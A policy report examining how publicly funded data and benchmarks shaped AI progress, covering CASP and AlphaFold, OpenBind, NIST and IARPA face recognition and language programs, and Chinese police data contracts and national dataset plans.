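Here $P_d$ is the percentage of residues within $d$ ångströms of the correct position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. A prediction with 60% of its residues within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 92% within 4 and 98% within 8 scores $(60+80+92+98)/4 = 82.5$.

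The older measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares each error before averaging, so a few badly misplaced residues can greatly increase the result. If a prediction has 90% of a protein almost exactly right but the last tenth points in the wrong direction, its root-mean-square deviation could be very large, while its GDT would still be about 90. According to a rough guide from Lupas and colleagues, a prediction with a GDT of 20 is largely random, one at 50 has the right overall shape, and one above 95 is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

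### Why progress was slow for two decades

At the first CASP, predictions for proteins with no known relatives were essentially random. After the second round, in 1996, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Scores improved until about 2002 and then, according to Lupas and colleagues, changed little until 2016. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement over the whole period, mostly on moderately difficult proteins, but also reports that hard ones still could not be predicted accurately.

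Researchers had two main approaches. Some simulated the physical forces that fold a protein, but the calculations became unmanageable even for proteins of moderate size. Others looked for a related protein whose structure was already in the archive, because related proteins keep much the same shape even when their sequences differ greatly. The early gains came from better search programs that found increasingly distant relatives, but the method did not help with proteins that had no relative of known structure.

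Progress came from evolutionary evidence. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other, so correlated mutations in a family of proteins can reveal which residues are close together. Researchers had tried to use this from the start of CASP, but they analysed the residues one pair at a time. If A touches B and B touches C, A and C may mutate together without touching, and this method could not distinguish such pairs from those that do touch. From around 2010, new statistical methods considered all the pairs at once, while cheap genome sequencing supplied many more sequences to compare. In 2017 researchers showed that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, could produce good maps of which residues touch, even for small protein families, and could also estimate the distances between residues.

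CASP could therefore only measure the standstill, because the methods needed to end it had to come from elsewhere. A sponsor who required better scores at every round would have had good reason to cancel the contest by 2012. Keeping it going through those years may have been the most useful thing its funders did, though few people could have known that at the time.

### The results in 2018 and 2020

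In 2018 several leading groups used deep learning, and the best scores on hard targets rose from about 40 to over 60. DeepMind's first AlphaFold was the clear winner, though it had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets.

For the 2020 contest, DeepMind replaced the first AlphaFold with a completely different model. AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4 out of 100. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions were below 60. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi counted it as the best on 88 of 97 targets. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method.

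The results were good enough to arouse suspicion. Before the organisers revealed who the leading group was, the assessor Nick Grishin remarked that it was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, proposed a test using a protein whose structure they had been unable to work out from their X-ray data for almost ten years. Because nobody knew the structure, it could not have been leaked. They solved it readily by starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction. The other teams' predictions had too many local errors to be a good starting point.

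DeepMind also tested the system on structures added to the archive after its training data ended, and found that its high accuracy extended beyond the 87 sections in the CASP contest. The median error was 1.46 ångströms for 3,144 protein chains without a close relative in the training set. This is somewhat worse than in CASP, but the test was harder because it scored whole chains rather than separate sections.

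Moult concluded that the problem was solved for single protein chains. Lupas and colleagues broadly agree but point out that biologists want to know more than a protein's fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 did not predict how a protein moves or how it changes when it interacts with another molecule.

### How much of this was due to public programs

The evidence is strongest that public data made AlphaFold possible. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* states that AlphaFold would have been impossible without the structures in the Protein Data Bank. In support of this, Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind found that their network could reach high accuracy when trained on that archive alone. They improved it further by using a trained version to predict about 350,000 more structures and adding the most confident predictions to the training data, but that version had also learned from the archive. A company probably would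 not have spent billions of dollars on experiments to train one model.

Every team had access to the same structures, however, so the archive did not guarantee success. According to *John Jumper* (2025), another summary of the talk, AlphaFold 2 was at least as accurate as the first AlphaFold when trained on only 1% of the data. Jumper concluded that research had been worth a hundredfold increase in data. This is a fair point about the value of ideas, but with 1% of the data the new system only reached the standard of 2018, well short of experimental accuracy, so DeepMind needed a large archive as well as a better method.

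CASP's contribution is harder to isolate. Yusuf Roohani of the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, told The Scientist for its article *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that CASP had "really formalized" the task. EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, lists a well-run competition with open rules among the factors in AlphaFold's success. Free training data and a trusted score probably make a problem attractive to an AI company looking for scientific work, and the Chinese company Tencent also had a system in the 2020 contest. But DeepMind could have measured its own progress without CASP by holding back recent structures, as it did for its additional test. It would have had more trouble convincing other people, since an assessor wondered about cheating even after a blind test.

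The method came mainly from DeepMind. The company adapted attention, a technique from language processing that lets a network weight some parts of its input more heavily than others, and trained the whole system together, from the sequence to the finished structure. AlQuraishi had publicly proposed this kind of end-to-end training after the 2018 contest, but DeepMind had the people and computers to make it work. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* gives DeepMind's total expenses as £595 million, of which AlphaFold was only a fraction. CASP's NIH grant was worth less than $640,000 in 2024.

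Academic groups might well have matched AlphaFold's results later without DeepMind, since deep learning was already raising their scores in 2018, but it is difficult to see how anyone could have done so without the archive. There is therefore a strong case that the advance depended on the public data. But this is weak evidence that governments can steer AI deliberately, because the funders wanted structures for biology and the AI system came almost fifty years later. Proteins also suit a benchmark unusually well, because experiments provide an objective answer.

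In return, the public got free access to predicted structures for over 214 million protein sequences, in a database run by DeepMind and EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*).

### CASP since 2024

CASP now needs harder tasks, as DARPA did whenever its speech tasks became too easy. The 2024 results suggested a plateau, and for 2026 the organisers concentrated on problems that deep learning still handles badly, including immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, and proteins with small molecules or RNA attached. Under the rule of thumb in the call for targets, a structure is probably too easy for CASP if AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's later system, can predict it well.

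It is unclear whether NIH has renewed its funding for the contest. NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025. The footer of the contest's website still names an NIH institute as its sponsor (CASP, 2026), but that line could date from before the grant ended. The 2026 round went ahead, with more than 100 research centres submitting predictions.

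Public institutions also did well in that round. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin won several first places, including one for immune complexes. The team ran several prediction programs in parallel on a state supercomputer and selected the best candidates. The rankings only compare teams with one another, so they do not show that the problem of immune complexes is solved.

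### OpenBind and other new data

Medicinal chemists want to know which small molecules will attach to a protein, and how strongly. AI has helped less with this, largely because data is scarce. AlQuraishi told Drug Target Review that no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank exists for complexes of proteins and drugs. OpenBind, a British project that began in 2025, is an attempt to build one. Diamond Light Source, the national X-ray facility, leads it, and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supported its first phase.

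OpenBind's first release, in 2026, contains X-ray images of 699 compounds attached to a protein from the virus EV-A71, with binding strengths for 601 of them, according to the University of Oxford. OpenBind also published a predictive model, which it trained on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI. The measurements were not in earlier public training sets, so other developers can use them to test their models, according to Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026). The test is valid only for models that have not since trained on the measurements.

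OpenBind made 800 measurements in seven months, according to Labmate Online's *OpenBind releases first open AI-ready dataset to accelerate drug discovery*. This is fast by past standards, but the project aims for more than 500,000 complexes in five years, according to the recruitment site AcademicJobs. That would require a rate about 70 times higher. The data so far covers a single protein, and it is too early to say whether it has changed what anyone else builds.

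Still, OpenBind is a better example of steering than the Protein Data Bank, since its organisers are collecting data specifically for AI and can choose which proteins to study. Private sponsors have started similar work. In autumn 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the laboratory company Adaptyv offered more than $1 million of laboratory tests for proteins contestants had designed with AI, and Adaptyv promises in *Protein Design Competition* to publish all the results. A public agency that wants to add something should probably look for data that companies would not pay for or share.

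Biological data is also dual use. Measurements of which compounds attach to a viral protein help chemists design drugs against the virus, but they could in principle help someone look for mutations that would make those drugs fail. Predictions of how antibodies attach to viruses could likewise help people design vaccines or evade them. The danger from one dataset on EV-A71, a virus that usually causes a mild childhood illness, is presumably small. But nobody can recall a free dataset once others have copied it, and the open access that let DeepMind train on the Protein Data Bank extends to everyone else. A sponsor can most easily deal with this risk before the experiments begin, when it is still deciding which proteins to study and which results to publish.

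## How US agencies used data to direct face recognition and language tools

A sponsor that pays for test data decides what the examples look like, and researchers then work on whatever makes those examples hard. In face recognition, US defence and intelligence agencies began with posed portraits and moved on to photographs of people not looking at the camera. A system that works only on posed portraits can check a passport, but picking a stranger out of a crowd requires one that also works on unposed photographs.

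### FERET and posed photographs

In the early 1990s, researchers often reported recognising more than 95% of faces, usually in collections of fewer than 50 people. Most laboratories used their own photographs, so nobody could compare the results. NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)* describes the program that tried to fix this. The Defense Department's counterdrug technology office started FERET in 1993 to develop face recognition that could help security, intelligence and law enforcement staff. By 1998 it had spent more than $6.5 million on research contracts, a shared image collection and independent tests.

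The organisers collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people in 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996, using the same equipment each time. Some people came back more than two years after their first sitting, which let researchers study for the first time how changes in appearance over a year or more affect recognition.

The organisers chose how the tests got harder. In August 1994, systems had to find a face among 316 people, reject strangers and recognise turned faces. The March 1995 test used 817 people and put more emphasis on pairs of photographs from different dates. The final test, in September 1996, required more than 12 million comparisons. It gave separate results for photographs taken on the same day, on different days, more than a year apart and in different lighting, differences that would matter to an agency with an old photograph on file.

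Several groups took part in FERET without its funding, and the organisers gave the development images to more than 100 groups outside the program. NIST credits FERET's algorithms as the foundation of commercial systems, but that account dates from around 2000. Neural networks have since replaced the methods of the time, though FERET's way of testing outlasted them.

### Two kinds of error

NIST has run tests for face recognition vendors since about 2000. Companies and universities voluntarily submit finished programs. NIST runs them on photographs it withholds from the developers and publishes each developer's results by name.

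A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares that both photographs show the same person. It can therefore make two kinds of error:

$$\text{false match rate} = \frac{\text{pairs of different people scoring at or above the threshold}}{\text{all pairs of different people}}$$

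$$\text{false non-match rate} = \frac{\text{pairs of the same person scoring below the threshold}}{\text{all pairs of the same person}}$$

Suppose a face recognition system gives scores of 4.1, 3.6, 3.3 and 2.7 to four same-person pairs of photographs, and 3.4, 2.2, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.4 to five different-person pairs. With a threshold of 3.0, it misses one of the four same-person pairs and wrongly accepts one of the five different-person pairs, so the false non-match rate is 25% and the false match rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 3.5 removes the false match, but the system then misses two same-person pairs, and the false non-match rate rises to 50%. Because a developer can lower one rate by letting the other rise, a test has to fix one rate before it can rank systems by the other.

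Real false match rates are far lower, but the chance of a false match grows with the number of photographs searched. At a rate of 0.003%, a system that compares a stranger with each of 10,000 stored photographs would produce at least one false match in about a quarter of searches, if the comparisons were independent.

*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that face recognition errors have roughly halved every two years over several decades of NIST testing. In comparisons of good portraits at a false match rate of 0.003%, the best system in January 2025 missed a little more than one true match in 800, a third of the error rate in 2020.

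These figures come mostly from photographs of people who stood still in front of an official camera. The system that was best at searching mugshots missed about one person in 500 on that task, but about one in 30 when it matched photographs from a kiosk against visa portraits. NIST used the photographs that government offices had, and those offices mainly wanted to check documents and search police files.

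### Janus and the faces that earlier datasets left out

IARPA's Janus program, announced in 2013, aimed to recognize faces in any position and light. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an academic dataset from 2007, already contained news photographs from the web. By 2014, the best systems correctly matched about 99% of pairs showing the same person on datasets of this kind, while wrongly matching 1% of pairs showing different people.

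Klare, Klein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition* that these scores were misleading. The creators of the older datasets had found the faces with a standard detection program designed for people facing almost straight ahead, which left many of the difficult pictures out of the recognition tests.

The Janus team built its first dataset, IJB-A, without that filter. It picked 500 people from around the world, such as the Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe, and searched the internet for images with a Creative Commons licence, which lets others redistribute them. The team collected 5,712 images and 2,085 videos. Paid online workers marked the faces by hand, and the team gathered about 1.5 million annotations. In many of the pictures only one eye is visible. The test was also harder because each false pair showed two people of the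 same sex and similar skin colour.

Klare and colleagues tested two existing systems on IJB-A. One was a government-owned system competitive with the best published methods, and the other was OpenBR, which was free software. The table shows the share of true matches each system missed.

| False match rate allowed | Government system | OpenBR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 57% |
| 1% | 59% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 90% |

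At a false match rate of 1%, face recognition systems missed about 1% of true matches on the older datasets and 59% on IJB-A. The datasets probably account for most of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because different systems produced the two figures.

Within months, Chen, Patel and Chellappa (2015) evaluated a deep neural network on the new task in *Unconstrained Face Verification using Deep CNN Features*. IARPA followed with two larger datasets, IJB-B and IJB-C, and with IJB-S, which uses surveillance video. It also held a face recognition prize challenge in 2017, which NIST includes in its list of test reports.

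The ability that Janus was meant to develop now exists. Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's tests, placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a collection with 12 million other people and searched for it using other pictures of himself. Grother (2026) reports in *Face Recognition* that algorithms from about 2023 found the portrait from a picture with his head turned 60 degrees, and that in 2026 algorithms found it from a full profile. The systems in the table would have had almost no chance of succeeding at a search like this. However, one man's photographs aren't enough to calculate an error rate, and Grother lists very poor images, children, injuries and long gaps in time among the remaining difficulties.

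It is much less clear how much of this Janus caused. Deep networks had already transformed face recognition by 2014, before IJB-A came out. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Meta and Google could train on perhaps more than 100 million photographs that their users had uploaded and labelled. The five hundred people in IJB-A were far too few to train a system of that kind, so it mattered mainly as a test. Companies that sort people's snapshots also needed to recognise turned and badly lit faces, and would probably have worked on them anyway. Janus gave researchers a public measure of the problem at a time when scores on older tests made it look nearly solved.

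### The 2019 study of demographic differences

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured these differences by running 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from immigration benefit applications, and pictures taken at border crossings. Race was recorded for the mugshots. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

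The team used one threshold for everyone, as real systems do. Many academic studies had instead adjusted the threshold for each group to equalize false match rates, which hides the most important difference between groups, how often each is falsely matched at the same threshold.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the immigration portraits, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and the elderly also had higher rates.

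Several algorithms from China reversed part of this pattern, with low false match rates for East Asian faces. The study did not investigate causes, but Grother told NIST that the results for algorithms from Asia were "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data might produce fairer outcomes.

Six developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied search algorithms for which the team could detect no difference in false positives. The Security Industry Association (2020) emphasised this result and said it called claims of inherent bias into question. Its summary was selective, because most of the algorithms did have gaps. But the association had a point, since a few companies had shown that large gaps were avoidable in searches, and their algorithms were among the most accurate.

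### What vendors did with a second score

NIST had been giving developers demographic results since 2017, hoping that they would reduce the differences between groups. Grother and colleagues admitted that a prime incentive for developers was still to reduce false non-matches overall. They said NIST would start to report scores that encouraged equal false match rates across groups. The later tests are therefore a rough experiment on whether publishing a second score changes what companies improve.

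NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives that score. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its false match rate is 0.003% overall, then measures the rate separately for 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. The simplest summary is the worst group's rate divided by the best group's, which would be 1 if the algorithm had the same rate for every group.

At least one vendor used the new score to compete. In 2022 Idemia announced that its algorithm was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competitors, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms in latest NIST*. Brendan Klare, who led the IJB-A paper and is now chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that NIST's tests had helped his company find and reduce differences in performance between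 racial groups.

The Federation followed several leading companies through successive versions of their algorithms. Within two or three years, some had substantially narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups, in both absolute and relative terms. Others had reduced errors for every group but not the ratio between groups, which in some cases had grown.

The best systems also still have large gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. In March 2025 the top algorithm wrongly matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000. Averaged over the top ten algorithms, the false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans. Small groups and mislabelled photographs make such ratios noisy, and Klare says the racial difference his company sees in practice is only about 1.5 to one.

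The make-up of the stored collection also affects false positives in searches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes an algorithm with about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for European women. The collection held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for false matches, but this could explain only a small part of the gap.

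The second score seems to have influenced some vendors, but much less than the first did. One likely reason is that it affected only their reputations. NIST does not certify products, and its table shows overall accuracy first so that readers can start with the most accurate algorithms. The Federation suggests that government purchasing rules could require companies to take part in such tests and publish the results. A buyer could go further and refuse any algorithm whose performance on its worst group fell below a standard.

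The improvements are hard to credit to NIST alone, because vendors were already under public pressure before its 2019 study appeared. In 2018 *Gender Shades*, an academic study, found that programs for guessing a person's sex did much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, and Microsoft quickly improved its program by balancing its training data.

### Languages with little data

IARPA also chose demanding test conditions for language tools. In the 2010s its Babel program collected telephone conversations in languages with little transcribed speech, and asked research teams to build systems that could find spoken keywords in them. NIST ran a public test of keyword search, OpenKWS, which used a new language each year. Years spent perfecting a system for one language would help a team little in such a test, so teams needed methods they could adapt to a new language quickly and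 cheaply.

MATERIAL, IARPA's later program for finding and summarising foreign-language documents, put similar pressure on researchers. According to NIST, the systems had only a limited number of sentences paired with translations and no examples for adapting to particular subjects, yet they had to handle new subjects and kinds of text. The summaries had to let an English-speaking analyst judge at a glance whether a document was relevant. Under these rules, teams could not win by collecting far more translations than anyone else, which is how a company would normally improve a translation system.

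Both programs have ended, but the Linguistic Data Consortium still distributes Babel's recordings, so people who never took part can train on them. Keyword search continued in another NIST series until 2020. DARPA ran its own program for rapid, low-cost language tools, LORELEI, from 2016 to 2019, with a parallel test for outsiders. This is better evidence that government sponsors stayed interested than that companies changed what they built.

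### IARPA's reasoning in 2016

*IARPA Request For Information* (Wright, 2016) reproduced for computing researchers a public request for ideas in which IARPA explained why it thought data could direct AI. Old algorithms had recently come close to human performance in speech and image recognition, translation and video games, once they had fast computers and large amounts of suitable training data, although people had long assumed that progress depended on new algorithms. IARPA inferred that many other problems might be solvable soon "if the right training resources become widely available".

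The agency asked which problems would benefit most, what data they needed, what it would cost to collect and maintain that data, who would use it and how, and whether an annual challenge should accompany the data. It cited the ImageNet image recognition contest as a model.

The argument is plausible, and AlphaFold later fitted it fairly well. But the examples came from fields where data was already plentiful, and IARPA could not know how many other problems lacked only data. ImageNet also came from university researchers, so it is weak evidence that an intelligence agency has to organise such contests.

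The request mentioned legal obstacles, but none of its questions was directly about who might be harmed if the problem were solved. IARPA did later apply its methods to a safety problem through TrojAI, a program to detect hidden sabotage in AI models.

### Consent, surveillance and the agencies' case

The people in the FERET photographs sat for them, but most people in later collections had no say in being included. The copyright holder, usually the photographer, grants a picture's Creative Commons licence, and Klare and colleagues describe the licence without mentioning consent from the people pictured. Many were public figures, but a politician who accepts press photographs has not necessarily agreed to their use in training face recognition.

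NIST's tests used photographs of people who could hardly refuse, because the police had arrested them or they wanted to enter the country. At the US border today, citizens can opt out of face recognition and the government deletes their photographs after 12 hours, but it requires non-citizens to take part and keeps their photographs for 75 years. However, NIST does not give its images to developers, which protects both the test and the people photographed, whereas anyone could download IJB-A.

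By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to face recognition, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a system matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded attacker. The software contributed only partly to the error, because police also steered the victim toward identifying Gatlin.

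In face recognition, the confidence threshold can matter as much as the algorithm. Amazon's system wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and a disproportionate number of them were people of color. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, while Amazon recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that a system with such a default was dangerous.

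Better performance on poor images could prevent some of these mistakes, which is an argument for Janus. But it could also encourage police to run many more searches, which could increase the total number of mistakes even if each search is more reliable. Greater accuracy also doesn't address objections to surveillance itself. People who object to it worry that others will avoid protests if the authorities can identify everyone there, and an algorithm with equal error rates for all groups would identify protesters even more reliably. China has already used face recognition to watch its Uyghur population. On this view, a public program should not have aimed to recognise people who are not cooperating, however well it was run.

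The agencies wanted to recognize faces in uncontrolled images so that they could find suspects and people on watch lists. The same ability has had benefits that few people would want to give up. Police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and American investigators have used it to find victims of sex trafficking. Missing children and protesters do not pose for the camera, so a dataset of uncontrolled images helps identify both, and IARPA could not have chosen pictures that helped only with finding the children.

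NIST's role is easier to defend. Without NIST's tests, companies would still have sold face recognition, but buyers would have had to rely on the sellers' own figures. The public would also know much less about how accuracy differs between demographic groups, since few companies had a reason to publish those differences.

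## What Chinese firms built after gaining access to police data

Chinese police forces buy face recognition software from private companies, and the company that runs the system gains access to police video of faces. Each contract gives this access to only one company, so economists can compare firms that gained a lot of data with firms that gained little, which is impossible for a dataset that anyone can download. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) makes this comparison, and is probably the strongest quantitative evidence that state data changes what companies make.

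### Firms, contracts and cameras

The economists identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make face recognition software and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 of these were between a public security agency, usually the police, and one of the firms. In one contract from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images.

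To see what the firms made, the economists used a government register in which Chinese companies must record new software and major upgrades. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest by type of customer. For example, a "visual recognition system for smart retail" counted as commercial software and a system for monitoring traffic on main roads as government software. The network chose the right type of customer only 72% of the time, so the counts are somewhat noisy.

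The economists could not see how much video each firm received, so they counted the high-resolution surveillance cameras that authorities in each prefecture (a level of local government below the province) had bought before the contract, and divided by the population. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture was above the median and data-scarce if it was below. They used cameras per person because an algorithm learns more from several images of the same face.

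Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, questioned the use of cameras per person in an earlier version of the paper. If Harbin had 100,000 cameras for 10.6 million people and Daqing had 50,000 for 2.9 million, Daqing would count as richer in data despite having half as many cameras. In the published version, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with the total number of cameras and got much the same result. Both measures are proxies for the actual amount of data, but random errors in them would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

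### The three differences

The study compares each firm's output before and after its first police contract. This controls for permanent differences between firms, such as the founder's talent. But the whole industry was growing, so most firms would have released more software anyway.

The economists therefore also compared firms with others at a different stage in the same half-year, such as those that had not yet signed their first contract. This removes growth common to the industry. The remaining growth could still come from the money, prestige or official contacts that a police contract brings.

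For this reason they compared the change after a data-rich contract with the change after a data-scarce one. Both kinds of contract bring money and prestige, so the remaining difference should mostly reflect the data. In a single equation, this is

$$y_{it} = \sum_k \beta_k D^k_{it}\,\text{Rich}_i + \sum_k \delta_k D^k_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of products that firm $i$ has released by half-year $t$, and $D^k_{it}$ is 1 if the firm signed its first contract $k$ half-years earlier and 0 otherwise. $\text{Rich}_i$ is 1 if that contract was data-rich. $\gamma_i$ and $\alpha_t$ account for permanent differences between firms and changes common to all of them, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error term. The coefficients $\beta_k$ measure the extra products that followed a data-rich contract.

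| Time since first police contract | Extra commercial products | Extra government products |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 year | 1.0* | 0.8 |
| 18 months | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 1.2* |
| 2.5 years | 1.2* | 1.8* |
| 3 years | 1.9* | 2.9* |

The asterisks mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level. After three years, firms with data-rich contracts had released 1.9 more commercial products, equal to 20% of what they had typically released before the contract. The estimate has a wide range, from about 0.8 to 2.9 products, and the gain did not grow steadily. Bombardini considered even the earlier version's estimate of about one extra product very large, comparable to a 10% subsidy.

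But after allowing for industry trends, firms with data-scarce contracts also released 5.8 more commercial products over the three years. The additional data therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the increase at data-rich firms. The rest came from factors common to both groups, including the smaller amount of data that data-scarce contracts provided.

### Why police data helps sell software to shops

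Data can be used for more than one purpose without being used up. A firm can train an algorithm on police video to follow a face from one camera to the next, then adapt it to follow shoppers around a store. Even if the rules prevent the firm from taking the video away, the trained algorithm retains much of what it learned from it.

Unlike data and algorithms, engineers can work on only one thing at a time, so a large police project could have taken them away from commercial products and reduced commercial software output. Since commercial and government software both increased, the benefit of sharing data and algorithms seems to have outweighed any loss of engineers' time.

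Firms might instead have benefited from the experience of handling huge datasets. After data-rich contracts, they released more software for storing and transmitting data, which suggests that they did learn from this experience. But when Beraja and colleagues allowed for how much of this software each firm had made before its contract, the estimated effect on commercial AI products barely changed. They concluded that the data and algorithms themselves had an important direct effect. The evidence is indirect because nobody observed firms reusing the video. Bombardini asked whether the government restricts such reuse.

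### Money, reputation and better firms

The results held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for the contract's value, the wording of its tasks and local income per person, since richer places may have more commercial customers. To test whether reputation explained the results, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary. Customers should learn little about such a company from a new contract, yet data-rich contracts still had a larger effect. The results also held when they excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and when they excluded those from a firm's home province, where it would probably have the best political connections.

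It is harder to rule out that better firms won the data-rich contracts. The firms that won them were older on average, had $35 million in capital compared with $20 million for the others, and had already released more software. The comparison removes the effect of permanent advantages, and the two groups' output did not differ significantly in the two years before the contract. Controlling for age, capital, funding rounds and earlier output also made little difference. However, Bombardini wondered whether prefectures with many cameras pick firms with better growth prospects. If officials could recognise promise that a firm's record did not yet show, these checks would not fully remove the problem.

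More firms competed for data-rich contracts, and they submitted lower bids, which suggests that they knew the data was valuable. Some may have accepted less money in exchange for the video, although strong competition could also have pushed the price down.

### Unrest, procurement and "AI-tocracy"

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines why local governments buy this software and whether it works. It combines the contracts with reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. After a quarter with more unrest, local police bought more face recognition software and cameras. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was followed by an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in software purchases.

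Local governments might buy the software for reasons that also cause unrest, so the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which officials cannot control. Unrest predicted partly from the weather also led to more purchases. Weather that normally encourages unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more of the software. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no such effect, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to local governments being more modern in general.

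Each software maker also released about ten more products, five of them commercial, within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest. The researchers then compared these firms with firms that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. In the simplest comparison, the police contracts led to 5.5 more commercial products. With controls for firm size and contract value, the estimate fell to about two and was not statistically significant. When the researchers used the weather to predict unrest, the estimate with the same controls was 1.6 and significant. They argue that controlling for contract value removes part of the real effect. The direction of the result seems fairly reliable, but its size seems much less reliable.

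Repression and innovation can therefore reinforce each other, because unrest leads to purchases that help control later unrest and help firms develop more products. Firms that won the police contracts were also more likely to start exporting. The researchers do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

### How far the results reach

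Product counts do not measure quality, but Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman got similar results when they counted only major versions. They also found an increase in video software, which is especially demanding. *AI-tocracy* reports that Chinese firms held the top four places in the US government's accuracy tests at the time, but this does not show that police data caused their high ranking.

Because all the firms in both studies already made face recognition software, the results are good evidence that government data led to more products, but weaker evidence that it changed the direction of AI. The clearest sign of a change in direction is that data-rich contracts increased government software more than commercial software. Beraja, Kao and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the growth of face recognition held back other kinds of AI.

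Face recognition needs unusually large amounts of data, and the police have video that companies could not easily collect themselves. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman suggest that health records and satellite data might have similar effects, but they did not test this. Where companies already have enough data, government data would probably add little.

The studies also concern data that only some firms could use, unlike an open dataset such as the Protein Data Bank. Exclusive data gives a firm an advantage over its rivals, so part of its gain could come from their losses, and it may discourage new firms from entering. *AI-tocracy* found no sign that firms without contracts lost out, at least within face recognition. An open dataset also helps newcomers, but it gives no company a lead. Opening police video to everyone would also make the loss of privacy much worse. Bombardini called the harm to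 privacy and personal freedom the "elephant in the room" even with access limited to a few firms.

### China's national dataset program

China now wants to supply AI developers with data in many more fields. The National Data Administration, created in 2023, issued a plan in June 2026 for "high-quality" datasets in 19 sectors, including health care, manufacturing, farming and public security, and in five newer areas such as robotics and self-driving vehicles. Hoffman (2026) explains in *Databases Centralized for AI Development* that the official standards for these datasets require a "correct" viewpoint as well as technical quality. Data that violates "socialist core values" does not qualify. The government is therefore trying to influence both what models learn and which industries use them.

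The April draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) sets vague targets for the end of 2028: "a number of" datasets, example applications, companies and standards. Total spending is also hard to establish, because the agency asks local governments to set aside money for buying data and encourages state-owned companies, AI firms and investors to contribute.

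China had about 35,000 high-quality datasets in June 2025, totalling 400 petabytes (400 million gigabytes), according to Hoffman. By August 2026 it had more than 126,000 datasets totalling 1,815 petabytes, according to GDN Online (2026). These figures measure the program's output and don't show whether it has improved any AI system. Size is also a poor guide to usefulness, since a few hours of video can take up more space than a large library of text.

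Seven pilot cities employed about 140,000 data labellers by mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). The agency wants to move from simple labels toward specialist work, such as recording the steps of an expert's reasoning, and to let models do more of the routine labelling. In August it added 32 cities to the pilots, as MLex reported in *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026).

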